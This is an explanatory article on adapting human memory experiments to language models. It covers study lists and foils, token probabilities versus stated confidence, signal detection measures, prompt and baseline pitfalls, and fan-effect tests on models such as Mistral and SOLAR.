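# Testing language models' recall of facts, and their confidence in it, with experiments from cognitive psychology

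## Memory experiments in people and the language models they are applied to

To study memory, cognitive psychologists choose a set of facts or words for people to learn, test them on it, and often ask how sure they are of each answer. Since about 2022, researchers have run adapted versions of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers want to know when a model produces a fact correctly, what sort of errors it makes, and how well its confidence predicts whether it is right.

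In the study phase of a memory experiment, a person reads a couple of dozen sentences of the same form, such as "The doctor is in the park" and "The lawyer is in the church." In the test phase, questions such as "Is the doctor in the park?" appear on a screen, and the person presses a key for yes or no. Sentences from the list are called targets, and the right answer for them is yes. The experimenter mixes in foils, which are sentences that were not on the list. Good foils recombine familiar parts, as in "The doctor is in the church", where the doctor and the church were both on the list but not in the same sentence.

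The design goes back to the psychologist John Anderson. His *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (1983) describes an experiment in which people learned 26 facts of this kind and were then drilled with questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" until they answered all of them correctly. The drill tests recall, since the person has to produce the answer from a cue. The yes/no test that followed tests recognition, since the person only has to judge an answer shown on the screen. In Anderson's own example, the doctor was in the bank and the fireman was in the park, so "The doctor is in the park" was a foil. Whether a sentence is a target depends only on the list people learned, not on where any real doctor is.

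Anderson's participants made few mistakes, so their speed was the informative measure. They took about a tenth of a second longer to reject a foil than to accept a target. In other experiments, participants rate their confidence. *When increasing distraction helps learning*, a study of memory for images, uses a scale that includes "certain it is old" and "think it is old". "Old" is the usual word for a studied item.

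In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave language models nearly the same task. Their prompt (the text given to the model) starts with instructions and a list of people in places, arranged on Anderson's pattern. It then gives two worked examples, one about a mechanic in a mall and one about a pilot in an airport, and ends with the words "in the Park, the Doctor is". The model has to continue the text, and the two continuations that count are "present" and "absent".

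A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of fifty tokens therefore takes fifty runs. The doctor test takes only one, because the researchers need only the probabilities of "present" and "absent" at that point.

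### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

The word "study" has an unusual meaning here, because processing the list doesn't change the model. The list is part of the model's input text, and it is still there when the question comes.

Training changes a model by adjusting its billions of parameters, or weights, which store whatever the model retains from its training text. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the weights, so the model can produce it without a document to read from. The fact that the doctor is in the park is only in the context, the text that the model is currently reading, so the model loses it if the list is deleted from the prompt.

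Most experiments with study lists test facts in the context. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports seven kinds of memory experiment, run mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and states that the studied facts exist only in the context. But people who worry about what a chatbot knows are mostly concerned with facts stored in its weights, as when someone asks for the date of a treaty without supplying a document and gets a wrong date in a confident tone. Findings about study-list facts, such as those about doctors and parks, do not carry over to that case without a further argument.

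Some evidence suggests that, in people, findings from lists learned in the laboratory also apply to ordinary knowledge. Anderson reports an experiment with Lewis in which people learned invented facts about famous figures, for instance that Napoleon Bonaparte was from India. The more invented facts they had learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm true ones. The invented facts and the old knowledge evidently compete in the same memory. In a model, the list is in the prompt and the old knowledge is in the weights, and whether the two affect each other in a comparable way needs to be tested.

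There is a little evidence that knowledge in a model's weights interacts with information in its context. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues listed about half of the birds in a set and asked models whether a given bird was on the list. Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave the correct answer "absent" a lower probability when the missing bird was more typical, such as a robin. The prompt did not indicate which birds were typical, so the models must have learned this in training, and it influenced their judgement about the list. The effect appeared only after the researchers excluded answers with probabilities below a cut-off that they chose by looking at the data.

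Anderson used invented lists because real-world facts differ in many ways that an experimenter cannot control, such as how often a person has met them and alongside what other facts. This reason is stronger for language models, because their training text is far too large to check by hand and is often secret. With an invented list, the researcher knows exactly what information the model had to work from, but the list may test reading more than memory.

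### Four kinds of measurement

The simplest measurement is the model's answer. An answer is sampled when the program draws each token at random according to its probability. With the randomness switched off, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so repeating a trial adds no information. Cao and colleagues ran two smaller models this way and therefore had a single run per condition. With the randomness on, a model might answer "present" in seventeen of twenty repetitions, and that share is a rough measure of its confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

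Token probabilities are finer. Two models may both print "present", one having given the word a probability of .95 and the other .55, and the printed word hides the difference. Cao and colleagues turn the probabilities of the two answers into one score,

a = log [P(old) / P(new)]

With natural logarithms, probabilities of .9 and .1 give a score of about 2.2, equal probabilities give 0, and probabilities of .1 and .9 give about −2.2. In their largest experiment, Roberts and colleagues count a test item as accepted whenever the score is above zero, regardless of which word the model prints. They use probabilities where Anderson used response times, and they warn that the two are not necessarily analogous.

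A model can also state its confidence, much as a person gives a rating, with a percentage or a phrase like "I'm not sure". But it generates "70%" token by token, like any other text, and the number need not match the probability behind the answer. A model could give "present" a probability of .55 and then print "95% sure". In a common method that falls between token probabilities and stated confidence, the model answers, and the researcher asks in a second prompt whether the answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". Steyvers and Peters count this among the implicit measures, which in the studies they review usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

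The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from the prompt to its prediction. A researcher can record them and train a small classifier to predict from them, for example, whether the coming answer will be correct. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it when answering. The method also requires a copy of the model. Outside researchers can get one for open-weight models such as Mistral and Llama, whose developers publish the parameters, but not for GPT-4.1, which they reach through OpenAI's online service.

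### Hits, false alarms and d'

In a yes/no test, someone who says yes to everything accepts every target, and a researcher who looked only at targets would conclude that this person's memory was perfect. The test includes foils to expose this habit. The hit rate is the share of targets that the respondent accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils that the respondent wrongly accepts.

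Signal detection theory explains hit and false alarm rates together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that each test item produces some amount of evidence, such as a feeling of familiarity in a memory test. The respondent says yes when the evidence exceeds a level called the decision criterion. Targets produce more evidence than foils on average, but both vary, so the two distributions overlap. A more lenient criterion therefore produces more hits and more false alarms. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, apply the same reasoning to a witness who views a single suspect, separating the witness's willingness to identify the suspect from how well the witness remembers the face.

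The standard measure of how well a respondent tells targets from foils is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to standard-deviation units on the normal curve: z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, and z(.16) is about −1. So d' is the distance between the average target and the average foil, in standard deviations. At 0 the respondent cannot tell them apart. A companion measure gives the position of the criterion,

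c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

which is zero for a neutral respondent and negative for one who leans towards yes.

Suppose two respondents each judge 50 targets and 50 foils.

| Respondent | Targets accepted | Foils accepted | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 49 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |

The two are equally accurate, but B has a clearly higher d'. Its accuracy is no higher because it says yes too readily; with a neutral criterion, the same d' would give about 88% correct. The two measures differ because the z transform used to calculate d' stretches the scale near its ends. B says yes to 98% of targets rather than 80%, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, and to 38% of foils rather than 20%, a difference of only about half a standard deviation. This is why Stanislaw and Todorov warn against measuring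 memory by the proportion correct, which mixes sensitivity with the tendency to say yes or no.

d' has its own conditions. It is free of the respondent's bias only if the evidence for targets and the evidence for foils both follow normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal width particularly doubtful. In people the evidence is hidden, so researchers have to work out its spread indirectly, from confidence ratings. In a model the token probabilities put a version of it in plain view, and the widths that Cao and colleagues found were not equal: even in the easiest condition of their largest experiment, the middle half of the foil scores covered about twice the range of the middle half of the target scores. They therefore report a version of d' that allows for unequal spread beside the ordinary one. A hit rate of exactly 1, which models often reach on short lists,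 causes a smaller problem. Its z is infinite, and researchers have to nudge the counts slightly before they calculate.

### From reasoning puzzles to memory and confidence

The early work had little to do with memory. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's 2020 model classic tests of decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. On 12 well-known puzzles, GPT-3 gave six correct answers and six of the wrong answers that people typically give, but in one puzzle about turning over cards, listing the same four cards in a different order changed its correct answer to a wrong one. Binz and Schulz suspected that the puzzles were in GPT-3's training text, and then used tasks that they generated by program, as some later memory studies do with their lists. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3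 showed priming, the influence of an earlier item on the response to a later one, and several effects from the psychology of number, but not anchoring. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science*, describe the benchmark CogBench as ten behavioural measures from seven experiments. Roberts and colleagues (2024) searched the field for studies of the fan effect, in which facts that share a person or place interfere with one another, and found none. Work on confidence developed over the same period, much of it under the heading of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, date the interest in metacognition to 2023 and report that researchers still disagree about what the term should mean for a model and whether models have it.

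Experiments on memory and on confidence both bear on whether a model's confidence tracks the strength of its memory for a fact. For people, signal detection theory assumes that confidence rises with memory strength. It treats a confidence scale as a series of criteria on a single dimension of evidence, so "certain it is old" requires more evidence than "think it is old". Researchers cannot assume the same of a language model, because the percentage it prints can differ from the probability it gives to "present". They also use token probability sometimes to measure how firmly a model holds a fact and sometimes to measure its confidence. If the same number serves as both measures, they will agree by definition, so a test needs a measure of memory strength that does not come from the model's confidence.

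## Turning a human experiment into a test of a language model

In a paired-associate test, people study pairs of unrelated words, such as candle–river and ladder–onion. Later they see "candle" and have to produce "river". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model, like a person, remembers a pair better after studying it three times than after studying it once. She could put a list of pairs in the prompt, some printed once and others three times, and then test the model. But first she has to decide which number from the model to use as the measure of recall, what counts as a subject, which words to use, how to word the prompt, and which people to compare the model with.

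De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* that researchers still have no standard methods for making these choices, and they offer a common procedure that they tried on five classic experiments. Giving a human test to a model also assumes that a test valid for one population is valid for another. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance, and they check it carefully when they move a test between groups of people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the assumption is no safer when a test is moved from people to models.

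### A substitute for response time

A person takes longer to produce a weakly learned word, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, and the time it takes depends mostly on the hardware. Some researchers therefore count errors instead of measuring speed. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran text versions of 13 human tasks on 54 open-weight models. One was the Stroop task, in which the subject names a colour while ignoring a word that names a different one. Psychologists often time people on this task, but *CogBattery* compared only accuracy.

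Other researchers use token probability instead, under the linking assumption that the probability a model gives to an answer stands in for how easily a person would produce it. Some evidence for this comes from typicality. People largely agree on which members of a category are typical, and they retrieve those members more readily when they hear the category's name. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) gave nine small models prompts that each named one item and recorded the probability of the category name. In every model, and in nearly every category, the probability rose with how typical people find the item.

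This support is weak. Even in categories that are common in the training text, typicality explained at most about 20% of the variation in probability. The link to speed is also indirect, because the experiment didn't include timing people on the items given to the models. A token's probability can also fall for reasons unrelated to memory. After "candle goes with", a model might divide its probability between "river", "River" and "the", which lowers the probability of "river" even though the model has stored the pair. Comparing only the candidate words with one another partly solves this problem.

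A researcher can also ask the model for a judgment. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed that this can give different results from reading the model's probabilities directly. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities there. If the model reported its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same numbers.

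Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best performance. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with those from the direct readings. Models with above-chance scores also did better when a prompt showed a good and a bad sentence together than when it asked about one sentence alone. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, since it may have failed only at the extra task of reporting it.

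Those six models are old now, and Hu and Levy gave them no worked examples. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods on 21 open-weight models and found that both were accurate. Song also tested whether the models were reporting on themselves. If they were, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than a near-identical model's answers would, but Song found no evidence of this. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that null results are a weak basis for ruling out introspection, and that the two methods may not test the same ability. A model might use factual knowledge about language to judge sentences and something else to write them. All of this work is about language, so how far it applies to memory is an open question. But a model that continues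 "candle –" correctly and then fails a question about the list would show the same kind of gap.

In the paired-associate test, the choice of measure could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the researcher gives the cue in the format of the list and records the probability the model gives the right partner. She also runs a recognition test, asking whether a given pair was on the list. Her foils recombine studied words, as in candle–onion, and she combines words from repeated pairs only with each other. She computes the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no) for each pair. These invented numbers show one possible outcome.

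| Measure | Pairs studied once | Pairs studied three times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right partner | .80 | .95 |
| Recognition score, targets | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Recognition score, re-paired foils | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Targets minus foils | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Repetition improved the model's recall of the pairs but worsened its recognition of them. The model became more willing to accept any pair made of often-repeated words, and acceptance rose more for the foils than for the targets. Because the two measures can give opposite results, the researcher needs to decide in advance which one her claim is about. She should report the other too, since it takes little extra work.

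### One model is not a sample of people

Running a model forty times is not like testing forty people, because every run uses the same weights. If the model gives "river" a probability of .8, enough samples from the same prompt will recover that figure, as Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*. The standard error of the estimate is about .09 with 20 samples and about .009 with 2,000. A researcher can therefore make almost any difference between two conditions statistically significant by taking more samples, but the result still applies to only one model and one list. Testing two hundred lists of different words once each is a better use of computing time, because it shows whether the effect holds when the words change.

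A large set of models varies in size, training text and later tuning, but models in the same series have much in common, so they are not independent subjects. Hou and colleagues sorted their 54 models into 23 families and computed margins of error by randomly resampling whole families 5,000 times. For some of their main results, they also removed one family at a time to check whether any single family was responsible.

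Roberts and colleagues instead made a population out of a single model. Their tool, PopulationLM, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units to produce a slightly damaged copy. The tool keeps each selection fixed, so the researcher can run the whole experiment on every copy and compare conditions within each one, as with a human participant. Roberts and colleagues recommend using 50 copies with a tenth of the units off. The effects they were studying disappeared when more than half the units were off.

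The spread across such copies indicates how robust a behaviour is in one network. It doesn't measure differences between people, who have read and lived through different things, and Roberts and colleagues do not claim that the copies resemble a human group. They found a weaker overall link between probability and typicality in the populations of copies than in the intact models, and concluded that testing single models tends to overstate human-like effects. They may be right, but damage adds noise, which weakens correlations whether or not the original effect was genuine.

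The populations also produced a result that fits poorly with the linking assumption. One would expect the copies to disagree more about less typical items, and they did in models such as BERT, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. But in the GPT-type models, which predict the next word as chatbots do, the copies disagreed more about the typical items. Roberts and colleagues suspect this is because people rarely write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird." They could not check because GPT-2's training text was unavailable.

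Moore and colleagues looked for measures of a model's uncertainty that follow disagreement among people. They took 38 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, each with at least 5,079 respondents. None had a correct answer, so differences in knowledge could not distort the comparison. They measured human uncertainty by how evenly the respondents' answers were spread, and computed eight uncertainty measures for Llama and Mistral models. They single out three that correlated with the human data at .3 or more, in either direction, for most models:

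- the probability of each answer
- the variation in that probability across 30 dropout copies
- the entropy, or evenness, of the ten most probable tokens

None of them had the model rate its own answer. The entropy measure matched people better in smaller models, and the other two did so in larger ones. A regression that combined several measures did better than any single measure and reached a correlation of about .5 on questions it had not been fitted to.

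These correlations are modest. With one entropy value for each of the 38 questions, a correlation of .3 falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. A population can also split evenly on a question while every member is certain, so disagreement in a group is not the same as doubt in a person. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a group of people is comparable to one model.

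Some researchers create a "sample" by asking one model to play many characters, but the result may then depend on which characters they wrote. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and treated each model as one individual. They therefore left out some standard statistical checks, which need a proper sample of individuals. It remains unsettled whether a model is more like a person or a population, a question they credit partly to Löhn and colleagues.

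### Words and facts that the model has not already learned

Psychologists publish their word lists, so a model's training text may well include them. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) gives 14 pieces of advice, starting with finding out what the model might have learned about the test in training. She warns against using famous items, even slightly altered ones, because a model may still associate the altered item with the original.

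Her main case is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of fewer than 300 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the model has to work out which object is too small. By 2020 models scored over 90%, apparently by using knowledge of the physical and social world. Other researchers then deleted parts of the sentences so that the answer could no longer be worked out from the text. The models still did better than chance, which means word associations had been inflating their scores.

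The same check works for word pairs. The researcher removes the study list and measures the probability the model gives to each word's partner. Suppose a model gives "butter" a probability of .60 after "bread" without the list and .95 with it, and gives "river" .001 and .80 after "candle". Bread–butter has the higher final probability, but the list raised its log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], by only about 2.5, against 8.3 for candle–river. A researcher who looked only at the final probabilities would credit the model with remembering a pair that it could mostly have guessed.

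Researchers can also re-pair the words, so that candle goes with river and ladder with onion in half of the lists, and candle goes with onion and ladder with river in the other half. Any association the model already had between candle and river then helps in one half and hurts in the other. For longer facts, researchers generate names and invent events, so that the model can't have learned the answer in training. However, the model often breaks an unfamiliar name into several tokens, and the probability of the name is then the product of the tokens' probabilities, so it makes sense to compare only names with the same number of tokens.

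New items need checking too. Ivanova is wary of items written by a program or another model, since they may contain patterns that are especially easy for language models. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 reword their questionnaire items, and two researchers then corrected the results by hand. Hu and Levy built one of their sets from news articles published in late March 2023, after the models' training data ended. Such a set loses its value once newer models are trained on text from that month.

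New items also make it harder to use existing human results, because researchers then have to test people on them. For some of their tasks, Hou and colleagues kept the written items from the original human studies. This makes the comparison with people closer, but those items may have been in some models' training data, a risk that new items avoid.

### Instructions, examples and the order of answers

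A person who misunderstands a task can ask about it or will fail the practice round, but a model will still produce an answer, and the researcher may mistake its confusion for forgetting. In the n-back task, the subject says whether the current letter matches the one two or three steps earlier. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hu and Lewis (2025) suggesting that models may fail this task because they misunderstand it, not because they lack memory capacity. Ivanova recommends giving people and models the same help by default, and justifying any difference. Worked examples make the task clearer, but they can bias the answers. If all the examples end in "yes", the model may give "yes" a higher probability throughout the test.

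The order of the answer options can matter more than the wording of the question. When Jung and colleagues changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", most models kept at least three quarters of their answers. When they reversed the scale, so that "strongly agree" came before "strongly disagree", the models were far less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. Earlier research suggests that reversing the scale has little or no effect on people.

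This could also reverse the conclusion of the paired-associate test. Suppose the prompt asks which word went with "candle" and offers (1) river and (2) onion. Let m be the model's evidence for the right word, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and let b be an additional push towards whichever option comes first. The score for the right word is then

m + b when it comes first, and m − b when it comes second.

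If m is 1 and b is 1.5, the scores are 2.5 and −0.5. The most probable answer is then always right when the right word comes first and always wrong when it comes second. Two researchers who each used a different order would reach opposite conclusions about the same model's memory of the same list. Using both orders equally often gives 50% correct, which looks like guessing. Averaging the two scores cancels b and leaves 1, the value of m, which is evidence of memory. Hu and Levy ran both orders for their questions with two options and averaged the results.

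Jung and colleagues took each answer from the text that the model wrote, because earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found this more reliable than the probability of the first token. This is compatible with Hu and Levy's advice to read the probabilities of the words at issue, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". In a multiple-choice test, the first token may be only an option number or the start of "The answer is".

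The researcher also has to decide whether the test questions share one growing context. People take a test in a single sitting, and each question can affect the next. If a model's context grows in the same way, its answer "candle–river" stays in the prompt and works as another study trial, even if the answer is wrong. Pairs tested late then have an advantage or a handicap unrelated to how often they were on the list. Roberts and colleagues cleared the input after every prompt, and Jung and colleagues gave each item separately. In n-back, which depends on the sequence, Hou and colleagues left the earlier letters and the model's earlier answers in view. For word pairs, it is better to use a fresh copy of the list for each question, unless the researcher is studying the effects of testing.

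### The human baseline

Repeating a word list may not help a model that can already see the whole list. In their version of a standard word-list test, Hou and colleagues kept the written list in the prompt through five study rounds. People, who had no list in front of them, recalled about 1.5 more words with each round, while the models recalled about 0.3 fewer. Because the models could see the list, the nominally identical procedure gave them a task closer to copying than to the memory task people faced.

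Differences like this often push models to the ceiling of the scoring range, where no manipulation can show an effect. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People repeated an average of 6.88 digits in order, and every model repeated 20. The models were close to perfect on the other tasks too, and telling them to imitate a person with a limited memory usually changed little. Hou and colleagues tested 54 models, including some very small ones, on a similar task and found much lower scores. Their models did better than people on nine-digit sequences, averaging .750 against .327, but worse at repeating three digits backwards, averaging .611 against .961. Models' digit memory is therefore neither better nor worse than people's in general, and a researcher has to find the right difficulty for each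 set of models.

The experimenter can make the list longer, or use token probabilities, which may still vary when every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues took the material away and had the model answer only from notes it had stored, at most four and all short. This brought scores much closer to people's on several tasks, but the pattern of what the models forgot did not always become more human, so matching people's average score is not enough to show that a model forgets as they do.

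It is also not enough for an effect to go in the same direction in people and models. In the n-back task, some foils are lures, letters that appeared recently but at the wrong distance. Both people and models say "match" more often to lures than to ordinary foils. But in the 2-back version, the models also accepted 33% of the ordinary foils, compared with 7% for people. A paper that reported only the lure effect would miss this larger difference. For the word pairs, this means comparing people and models on hits and false alarms separately, for pairs studied once and for pairs studied three times, using the same measure for both. If the human result is a response time and the model's is a probability, the comparison depends entirely on the linking assumption.

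People's answers are not perfectly stable either. Jung and colleagues gave their original and reworded questionnaires to 150 people and compared the models' consistency with these people's. Most models fell within the human range. The models' scores also correlated across questionnaires much as theory predicts, with a correlation of .47 between sexism and racism. These results were encouraging by the usual standards, but the scores did not predict what the models did. When Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, the models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more bias. A paired-associate test could be checked in the same way, by seeing whether the models that do well on word pairs also keep track of who said what in a long document.

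## The fan effect: interference among facts that share an element

Someone who has learned one fact about a doctor and three about a lawyer will take longer to confirm a fact about the lawyer than the one about the doctor, even if she studied them all equally well. Psychologists call this the fan effect. The fan of an element, such as a person or a place, is the number of studied facts in which it appears. The name comes from diagrams in which lines fan out from each element to its facts. The effect is a form of interference, in which related facts make one another harder to retrieve.

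Researchers can use the fan effect to make a fact harder to retrieve without changing how often it was studied. They can then see whether a model's answers and confidence change, and for which test items.

### Anderson's experiment and two explanations of it

Anderson first reported the effect in 1974, using his sentences about people in places. A short list shows the arrangement:

- The doctor is in the bank.
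- The lawyer is in the park.
- The lawyer is in the church.
- The lawyer is in the school.
- The fireman is in the park.
- The sailor is in the park.

The doctor and the bank each have a fan of 1, and the lawyer and the park each have a fan of 3. "The lawyer is in the park" therefore shares an element with four other facts. "The lawyer is in the bank" is a foil whose person has a fan of 3 and whose place has a fan of 1. Anderson's full list had 26 facts about 16 people and 16 places. It combined person fans of 1, 2 and 3 with place fans of 1, 2 and 3, so he could measure the effects of person fan and place fan separately.

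Response times rose with the fan of the person and the fan of the place, for both targets and foils. Participants usually corrected their few errors immediately after pressing the wrong key, so Anderson attributed the errors to the pressure to answer quickly. Participants still knew the high-fan facts but needed more time to retrieve them.

Anderson explained the slowing with a theory that he and his colleagues developed into ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. In ACT-R, each fact has a level of activation, and the more active it is, the faster a person retrieves it. The activation of a fact is

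A = B + Σ W (S − ln fan)

The sum runs over the cues in the question, here the person and the place.

- A is the activation of the fact.
- B is its base level, which depends on how often and how recently the person studied it.
- W is the share of attention that goes to a cue. The shares add up to a fixed total.
- S is the strength of the link from a cue to a fact when the cue has only that one fact.
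- ln fan is the natural logarithm of the cue's fan, which is 0 for a fan of 1 and about 1.10 for a fan of 3.

If B is 0, S is 2, and the person and the place each get half of the attention, "The doctor is in the bank" has an activation of ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2. For "The lawyer is in the park", the sum is ½(2 − 1.10) + ½(2 − 1.10) = 0.90. ACT-R converts activation to retrieval time with T = F e^(−A), where F sets the scale. With F at one second, the results are as follows.

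| Fact | Person fan | Place fan | Activation | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is in the bank | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.14 s |
| The lawyer is in the church | 3 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.23 s |
| The lawyer is in the park | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.41 s |

Reading the question and pressing the key add time that does not depend on fan. B is the same in all three rows, so the fact about the lawyer in the park is stored as firmly as the one about the doctor. The lawyer fact is slower to retrieve because each cue divides its activation among three facts. A foil has no matching fact, so in ACT-R a person retrieves a similar one, finds that it doesn't match, and answers no. A higher fan slows that retrieval too.

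The psychologist Gabriel Radvansky and his colleagues proposed a different explanation. Radvansky and Zacks (1991), in *Mental Models and the Fan Effect*, found that people retrieved facts about several objects in one place faster than facts about one object in several places, and that several objects in one place produced no fan effect. ACT-R with equal attention to both cues does not predict this difference, because the number of shared elements is the same in both cases.

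Radvansky (2009), in *Spatial Directions and Situation Model Organization*, attributes the difference to the situations people imagine. A pay phone, a potted plant and a clock in one hotel fit into a single scene, so people store them together in one mental model, and the facts don't interfere with each other. If the same potted plant is in a hotel, a museum and an airport, people need three scenes and have to search among them. On this account, interference depends on how many mental models a question brings to mind, and additional facts increase it only if they add models.

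The account makes less clear-cut predictions about people in places. Many people can be in one park, and one person can visit many parks, so learners could organise the facts by place or by person. A witness stand holds only one person at a time, which favours models built around the person. *The organization of information retrieved from situation models* (Radvansky, 1998) found that people organised facts such as "The banker is on the witness stand" by place when they recalled them but by person when they recognised them.

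Anderson and Lynne Reder replied that ACT-R can produce unequal fan effects if participants pay more attention to one cue than to the other. A cue with a larger attention weight (W) loses more activation when its fan rises, so it has a larger fan effect. Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, disputed this account. The two theories make opposite predictions when an experimenter tells participants to organise the facts around one element. If that element is the person, building mental models around people should reduce the effect of person fan, whereas paying extra attention to people should increase it.

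Experimenters tested this by teaching two groups the same 28 facts, one group organising them by person and the other by place. In the person group, each additional fact about a person added 98 milliseconds to the response time, and each additional fact about a place added 63. In the place group, each additional fact about a place added 118 milliseconds, and each additional fact about a person added 73. This supports ACT-R, at least when people are told how to organise what they learn, but it doesn't explain why people organise objects by place without such instructions. Anyone looking for a fan effect in a language model should still expect person fan and place fan to have different effects, and should know which kind of material produced the human result used for comparison.

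### The first test on language models

Roberts and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on the fan effect in language models, testing RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and SOLAR. They used the probabilities of "present" and "absent" in place of response times, so their findings all depend on the linking assumption. They ran each test on 50 PopulationLM copies of a model and took the median.

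The experiment with lists of birds and other category members used typicality ratings. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured typicality in the 1970s and found that people are faster to decide that a robin is a bird than to decide that a penguin is. A typical member shares many features with other members of its category and few with members of other categories.

Typicality may be related to fan, because a robin shares its features with many birds, just as a high-fan park appears in sentences with many people. Silber and Fisher argued in 1989 that the fan effect is a special case of typicality, after finding both effects in COBWEB, a program that sorts items into categories. If they are right, a respondent should find it harder to judge whether a typical bird is on a list, because there are more similar birds to confuse it with.

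Roberts and colleagues used ten of Rosch's categories, each with about 60 members, and drew ten random lists for each model and category. As expected, when a bird was missing from the list, Mistral and SOLAR showed less confidence that it was absent if it was a typical bird. Llama-3 showed the same tendency slightly, and the other three models showed no relationship that met the researchers' standard.

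A fan effect would have lowered the probability of "present" for the more typical birds on the list. Mistral instead gave "present" a higher probability for typical birds, and in SOLAR the direction varied by category. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a fan effect requires uncertainty, and that a model has little of it once it finds the word in the prompt. They compare the task to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card can be sure it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than a strange one.

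Mistral's results also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require competition between memories. The model may be biased towards answering "present" for typical birds, whether or not they are on the list. This would lower its confidence that an unlisted robin is absent and raise its confidence that a listed robin is present. Mistral showed both effects. The bias could come from ordinary text, where a list of birds is more likely to include a robin than a kingfisher. In signal detection theory, it would be a more lenient criterion for typical birds.

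The other experiment followed Anderson more closely. Roberts and colleagues gave Mistral and SOLAR lists of 26 facts arranged like his, with people and places assigned at random on each trial. Random assignment prevented obvious pairs, such as a priest in a church, from always falling in the same condition. The researchers then correlated the probability of the correct answer with the fan of the person and with the fan of the place.

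| Test pairs | Person fan rises | Place fan rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, absent from the list | "absent" less probable | "absent" less probable, but a weaker relationship |
| SOLAR, absent from the list | "absent" less probable | "absent" more probable |
| Both models, on the list | no significant relationship | no significant relationship |

All four correlations for absent pairs were statistically significant at the 1% level. Three were in the direction of a fan effect, with the model less sure of its correct "absent" when the person appeared in more facts. None of the correlations for studied pairs was significant. People show the fan effect as slower responses to both studied and absent pairs, so the models reproduced at most the effect for absent pairs.

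SOLAR became more confident as place fan rose, the opposite of what the fan effect predicts. Roberts and colleagues call this a disruption of the fan effect and regard it as consistent with Radvansky's finding that person and place can have different effects. That comparison is weak, because Radvansky and Zacks found no slowing when several objects shared a place, which would correspond to no relationship between place fan and confidence. Their finding also concerned objects, whereas the models received material about people in ordinary places like parks and banks, for which Anderson found that both person fan and place fan slowed responses. Mistral's weaker effect of place fan is easier to reconcile with the human data, since ACT-R allows for unequal attention to person and place.

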